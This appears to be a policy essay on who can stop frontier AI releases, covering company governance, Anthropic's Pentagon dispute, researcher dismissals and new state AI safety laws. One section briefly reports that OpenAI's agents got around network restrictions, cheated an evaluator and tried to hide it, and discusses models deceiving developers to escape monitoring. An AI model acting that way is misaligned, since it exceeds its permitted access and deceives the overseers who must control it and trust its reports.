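|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the danger | Testing teams | Internal experts | Internal teams | Research and product teams |
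| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | The same experts, in a Risk Report | Internal safety staff | Internal reviewers |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils | Senior managers |
| Who can overrule them | The safety committee and the board | The board; also the Trust, in one special case | Google's executives and Alphabet's board | Zuckerberg; formally, the board |

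On paper, OpenAI has the strongest check, because a committee of its nonprofit can stop any release on safety grounds. Anthropic's trustees mostly have to act through the directors they elect, and may not succeed until after the launch. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo the harm the model has already done or recall a model that people have downloaded, such as one of Meta's Llama models.

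### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Early in 2026 Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said it intended to do neither of these things, and that a supplier should not dictate how the military operates. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not kept up with what AI could do with people's data.

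Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Dario Amodei publicly refused the day before. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage US systems. Anthropic sued in March and told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

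Anthropic gave up a government contract and risked far more business for a principle, which is stronger evidence of restraint than anything in its charter. Amodei announced the decision, and no public evidence shows that the Trust influenced it. The Trust's directors held only half the board seats at the time, so they could not have outvoted him even if they had wanted him to accept the government's terms.

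The structure may still have helped. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gave its directors a clear legal reason to accept the loss, and its largest investors had no votes to use against them. Reuters reported in March that some investors were urging the company to calm the dispute, and at an ordinary company those investors could have threatened to replace the board.

But ordinary companies have refused military work too. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has unusual governance, but its nonprofit parent did not lead it to the same choice. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department, which it said contained similar limits. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the safety committee reviewed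 that contract.

The pressure in this case came from a government, which can punish a company without owning any of its shares. The designers of these structures wanted to stop investors from taking control of powerful AI, and they largely overlooked this danger.

### The promise to pause

On 24 February, three days before Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic replaced the safety policy it was best known for. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* linked dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. If Anthropic could not put them in place at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the second standard alone.

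Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety case, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

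The argument is reasonable about the risk to the world, but it is awkward for the Trust. Anthropic built the Trust so that its directors could put safety ahead of profit. If stopping alone usually makes things worse, the directors' freedom to do so is much less useful.

Some people had relied on the old promise. One critic, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment and had said outsiders should hold the company to it. Anthropic can answer that it had called the policy a living document and published every change. It can also still pause whenever it likes, a freedom it made explicit in April, but that freedom does not oblige it to pause.

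Earlier changes had also loosened the company's policy. In its public log, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the policy's first year it finished one set of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders its security had to withstand, eight days before it first applied that security standard to a model. Each change has a plausible explanation, but a company is not very tightly bound by a rule it can rewrite just before the rule applies.

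Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, so the trustees have no veto. The February rewrite came when the Trust's directors held only half the board seats, and how they voted is not public. The Trust's directors became a majority on 14 April, and 15 days later Anthropic gave the trustees their new powers over outside reviews. No public evidence connects the two events, but their timing is the best available sign that the Trust has changed anything about how Anthropic handles safety. If the Trust did secure those powers, it gained better information but did not restore the old promise.

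### Researchers who were dismissed or resigned

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

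Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the messages. An employer may properly dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including people who work on safety. But the dispute shows why it matters that OpenAI has not published its definition of the safety and security matters its committee oversees, because whoever classifies the dispute largely decides who has power over it. If the dismissals were a question of confidentiality, as the company says, management would normally handle them, but if they affected how outsiders learn about dangerous models, as the researchers say, they concern something the committee exists to oversee.

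The three researchers also wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals might discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That would harm the committee too, since its part-time members depend on staff to tell them what is going wrong. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would begin assessing its models from inside the company. OpenAI had evidently not turned against METR, though it may have wanted more control over who talks to METR and how.

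Other researchers left by choice, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported that public attention surged afterwards. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

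David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. It could point to the August pause as evidence.

Neither company's special structure seems to have offered Coxon or Robinson a better option than leaving. Anthropic's employees can vote on one director if a board committee objects to the Trust's choice, but they cannot call a vote on a launch. Company policy lets them report possible violations anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. That helps when a manager breaks the rules, but not when an employee thinks the rules are too weak, as Coxon apparently did.

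The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff at the leading developers to resign, as others had. If many did, the companies would lose people they need. But the staff who remained would be the ones least inclined to object, and trustees and directors would have fewer people to warn them.

### Do developers with unusual governance behave better?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* offers a rough comparison of companies. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected public information and companies' survey answers on 35 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Eight independent experts graded each company.

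| Developer | Governance at the time | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with the Trust | C+ |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | C |
| xAI | Controlled by its founder | D |
| Meta | Controlled by its founder | D |

The two developers with unusual structures came first, as the designers of those structures would predict. But Google DeepMind, which has neither a trust nor a nonprofit above it, was only one grade step behind them and three ahead of xAI and Meta. Governance structure does not explain most of the differences. None of the companies earned more than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a global catastrophe.

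The grades are also partly circular, because a company's legal structure is one of the indicators. Anthropic can earn credit for having the Trust even if the Trust does nothing. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of those structures still listed xAI as a benefit corporation, more than a year after xAI had given up that status. xAI had not announced the change, and the mistake shows how hard it is to grade governance from public documents.

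The timing of the grades also indicates that something other than formal structure must have mattered, such as how much each company published or how many safety researchers it employed. When Anthropic received its C+, the Trust had elected only two of the company's five directors. OpenAI's grade rose from C in July 2025 to C+ in December, even though the company had in the meantime abolished the profit cap and narrowed the mission's priority over profit.

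Five companies are too few for a firm conclusion. If governance had no effect and the five were ranked at random, the two with unusual structures would still take the top two places one time in ten.

A more basic problem is that founders' beliefs may shape both a company's structure and how carefully it behaves. Anthropic's founders worried about dangerous AI, so they built a trust and hired safety researchers, but they might have run a careful company without the trust. Zuckerberg was less worried and did neither at Meta. Comparing the two companies therefore can't separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the founders' beliefs. One could separate them by watching what happens when a chief executive who doesn't care about safety replaces a founder who does, but no developer with a special structure has yet gone through that change.

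The most important powers have also rarely or never been used in public. If the trustees never oppose a launch, outsiders cannot tell whether management is careful or the trustees would not dare to object. The two delays that OpenAI's committee requested are better evidence, because a special body used its power and management complied. But OpenAI has not published the reasons for the delays, so outsiders cannot judge whether an ordinary board, or a cautious chief executive, would have done the same.

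## Oversight from outside the company

Insiders wrote most of the safeguards described so far and can change many of them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and xAI gave up its benefit corporation status without telling the public. OpenAI is only a partial exception, because its Foundation can still give up some of the powers that two attorneys general negotiated.

Even a safeguard that nobody could change would not bind a company's competitors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see no benefit for the world if OpenAI moves cautiously while Google or Microsoft races ahead. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that outsiders can question a developer, warn it or publish their concerns, but at most laboratories they cannot stop anything.

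A single developer can reduce the overall risk of accidents by reducing its own. If five developers each ran an independent 1% risk of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 4.9%. If one developer eliminated its risk, the chance would fall to about 3.9%, a worthwhile reduction. But if the danger comes from a capability that any of the five could release, such as expert help with biological weapons, one company's restraint only delays the danger until a rival catches up, so the rules have to cover every developer.

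### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that applies to every large developer, whoever controls it. The three laws share most of their definitions and much of their wording. They are *California SB 53* (2025), archived online by AGORA; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

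All three laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. This means the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. New York and Illinois do not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage, so their legislators were clearly thinking of harm to outsiders.

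| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
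| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

The figure for California's fines comes from the law firm ZwillGen. The three state laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, calls them a patchwork. A developer is unlikely to write separate, less careful procedures for the other 47 states.

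The framework rule does the most to strengthen companies' own promises. A developer must follow the framework it publishes, and New York and Illinois can fine it if it doesn't. It may change the framework, but it must publish any important change within 30 days and give its reasons. Any of these laws would therefore have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, provided that it explained why, which it did.

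California and Illinois give whistleblowers a route to the board. Large developers in both states must let safety staff report dangers anonymously and must send monthly updates to those who do. They must also share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone accused in them, a rule that appears in FindLaw's copy of the California provision. Directors like those who dismissed Sam Altman would no longer depend entirely on the chief executive, or on one worried colleague, to learn of problems. However, Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so neither law entitles them to see the reports.

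Protection for employees is also limited. The Illinois law covers people whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents, and it protects what they tell state or federal authorities and certain colleagues. Outside evaluators are not among those recipients, so the law would not protect Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR, for example, merely because METR tests models for danger.

### What an auditor would look at

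Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. From 2028 a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

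The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have enough authority. No other requirement in the three laws comes as close to a review of governance. At Anthropic, an auditor could ask whether the Responsible Scaling Officer has ever disagreed with the chief executive and what happened next.

But the auditor checks a company against rules the company wrote. If a framework lets the chief executive accept any remaining risk, the auditor can confirm only that the chief executive followed the procedure for doing so. A developer could also make compliance easy by keeping its framework vague or leaving things out, as OpenAI did with its Safety Advisory Group's role.

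### Where the laws stop short

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of the rules on incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that between May and July OpenAI's agents also got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. California's law was already in force, but three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and no such harm was reported.

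The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents may well have met it, since the tests were meant to measure hacking and not deception of OpenAI, but a lawyer could argue either side. The deadline would not have helped much in May, because engineers who noticed some of the unauthorised traffic did not understand its wider significance until July. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders could not use that law to check whether OpenAI had filed one.

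The fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.7 million an hour, so it takes in the maximum fine for a repeat violation in roughly 23 minutes. The New York and Illinois laws rule out private lawsuits over violations, so only the state can sue for these penalties. A public finding that a developer had ignored its own framework might cost it more in lost business than in fines.

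New York and Illinois also require developers to tell the state who owns them, but these disclosures would reveal little about who controls them. A private company must name everyone with a stake of at least 5%, while a publicly traded company only has to name owners of 50% or more. OpenAI would have to name the Foundation and Microsoft. If stakes are measured by shares rather than votes, Anthropic would have nobody to name, although its founders control the general vote.

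None of the three laws gives an official the power to stop a dangerous release. New York's legislators had wanted to ban developers from releasing any model that the developers themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act does not include the ban.

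Legislators can weaken a law much as a company can weaken its own policies, but they have to do it in public and for every developer at once.

### A special share for the public

Other reformers want to change who controls the companies. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) suggests giving a purpose trust a "golden share", which can outvote all the others. A committee of citizens would run the trust. Its members could be chosen by lot as a representative sample of the public, or elected by the people the company affects.

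The legal mechanism is plausible, since Anthropic's Class F share already outvotes all the ordinary shares and its Trust is a purpose trust. Unlike in Anthropic's arrangement, neither the founders nor sitting trustees would choose the people in charge.

A share that only outvotes others would still not stop a launch, because the citizens could probably replace the board only after the model was out. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* describes a share better suited to emergencies, which lets an outside organisation block the company's actions when it violates its mission in specified ways. If the charter listed "releasing a model above the company's own risk limit" as one of these violations, the organisation could block that release directly.

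Small groups chosen by lot are also unreliable representatives of the public. Suppose 60% of the public wants a particular model delayed. A random committee of five, the size of Anthropic's Trust, would have a majority for delay only 68% of the time. That rises to 85% with 25 members and about 98% with 101. A committee large enough to represent the public reliably would be slow to assemble and brief, and most of its members would depend on experts, including some from the company, to explain the evidence.

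Citizens' panels may therefore be better at setting rules in advance than at judging individual models. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes this role for them. Anthropic tried something similar in 2023, when it asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model and trained one on the result. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), which describes the experiment, argues that public institutions, not private ones, must have the authority to govern AI. Anthropic's participants only advised on a model's behaviour, and the company decided what to do with the advice.

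The Collective Intelligence Project admits that purpose trusts can make it harder to raise money, and that powerful owners may resist a trust if a company adopts it late. Now that Anthropic is listed, the owners' resistance looks like the greater obstacle, because Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's Foundation would have to give up power voluntarily, or a legislature would have to take it from them.

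### Shares and board seats for the state

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the most drastic transfer of control, a public fund that would take 50% of the stock in companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The government would use its votes and equal representation on each board to block harmful decisions and push for good ones. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), which describes the plan, shares Sanders's goals but rejects his method.

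If a government fund held half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares, it would have only about 25% of the general vote, because the founders' special share always carries 50.1%. Half the board seats would give the government far more influence. Its directors could block a decision, though they would need at least one other director's vote to pass one.

Sam Altman has suggested a much milder approach, in which OpenAI and other leading developers would each give 5% of their stock to a fund that pays dividends to the government and citizens. OpenAI's stake would be worth about $43 billion at its March 2026 valuation. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, which discusses a Financial Times report on the proposal, calls the plan's incentives perverse. The plan would share some of the profit without giving the public much say, and would give the government a financial reason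 to regulate the companies leniently.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein prefer to give the government one or a few board seats, or non-voting observers. Regulators would learn the company's plans and could object early, but could not run the company. They also suggest letting AI safety organisations choose some directors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would instead spread ownership across the world and sell shares with extra votes only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. That would make it harder for one rich buyer to take over, but people with no savings would still have no vote.

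### Private regulators with a public licence

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes a new kind of regulator that would leave control of the companies unchanged. The government would license several private bodies, and a developer could choose one to certify that the developer met a higher standard of care. In return, the developer could not be sued under tort law when customers misused its models.

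Ball thinks a single government agency would adapt too slowly. Developers update their models almost weekly, and nobody yet knows which safety methods work best, so Ball wants different regulators to try different approaches. These regulators would supervise the whole company, including its research and internal processes, instead of waiting for a model to pass a technical threshold.

Regulators that compete for customers may do so by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments while the banks selling those investments paid their fees. Ball's plan includes safeguards against such leniency, and the government could withdraw a bad regulator's licence, but only if it detected the problem.

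Developers would also get their legal protection before anyone knew whether the certificate meant much. Lawsuits could already recover only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe. Under Ball's plan, they might recover nothing if a customer's misuse caused the catastrophe, so the regulator's standard would have to provide all the pressure to prevent such misuse, some of which now comes from fear of lawsuits.

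### Publishing the arrangements and requiring a safety committee

Some reforms would require very little of the companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to publish who can stop a model and who answers for approving it. An acceptable answer would name a person, give the date the arrangement began, include a number that others could check, and describe a stop that has been used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped a model should disclose that.

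OpenAI could partly meet this standard by publishing the dates of the two delays its safety committee requested and the reasons for them. If Anthropic had stayed private, no securities rule would have forced it to publish its trust agreement. A legislature could require every large developer to publish its trust agreements, voting agreements and contracts with safety committees, with trade secrets removed, and there is no obvious good reason not to.

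The obvious weakness of publication, which Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge, is that the record may change nothing. They see publication as a first step that one company could take without waiting for its rivals. Later, contracts would give outsiders the power to stop a model, and laws would make the arrangement permanent.

Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. This would make safety some directors' explicit job, even at companies whose founders had no interest in trusts or nonprofits. The reform would change little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have such committees. It would matter more at newer companies such as Thinking Machines, but Mira Murati can outvote all the other directors there, so a committee that only advised the board would not restrain her. To do that, the committee would need members she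 could not remove, or its own power to stop a release.

### The case against relying on the state

Governments may handle powerful AI worse than the companies do. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that governments could become the most dangerous actors if they enter an arms race, because they would care more about gaining AI's military power than about limiting it. They also worry about regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they supervise.

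The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic illustrates the first worry. If federal officials had held half of Anthropic's board seats, they might have settled the dispute in the department's favour without a public argument. The three state laws would not have helped either, because their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude lawful federal government activity.

Rules also become outdated quickly. Ball estimated that AI algorithms become around 400% more efficient each year. If that means getting five times as much from each calculation, a capability that takes 10^27 calculations to train this year would take 2 × 10^26 next year and 4 × 10^25 the year after, which is below the states' threshold. Ball notes that many earlier thresholds already failed to cover reasoning models, which improve mainly through a later stage of training, even though these models were plainly at the frontier.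 California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

These are strong reasons not to give one national government control of the developers, but much weaker reasons to reject the state laws, which mostly require companies to write down their rules, follow them and report what goes wrong. State attorneys general do not buy AI for the armed forces, so they have less reason than the Defense Department to want the rules relaxed. The Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues, but Illinois passed its law anyway. A federal law could still override all three state laws.

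### What the law can settle

Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon about one time in 200, despite its safeguards. The chief executive wants to launch it because a rival is weeks ahead.

The company must have published a framework by the time it releases the model, and it must summarise its risk assessment at release. It may not mislead the public about the model's danger. A worried tester in California or Illinois can report the danger anonymously, and the directors must see the report within the quarter. The company's rival has the same duties. An auditor will later check whether the company followed its procedures.

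If the framework allows the chief executive to accept the risk, though, the launch is legal under all three state laws. Whether anyone could stop it would still depend on the company. OpenAI's safety committee has a veto, while at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can replace the board. A legislature could remove these differences by letting a public body block a release, but none of the three states has done so.

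Even such a body would see only the cases that reached it. The directors, and whoever can replace them, would still decide how much computing power to devote to safety research, whether to accept a military contract and whether to dismiss a chief executive who misleads the board.
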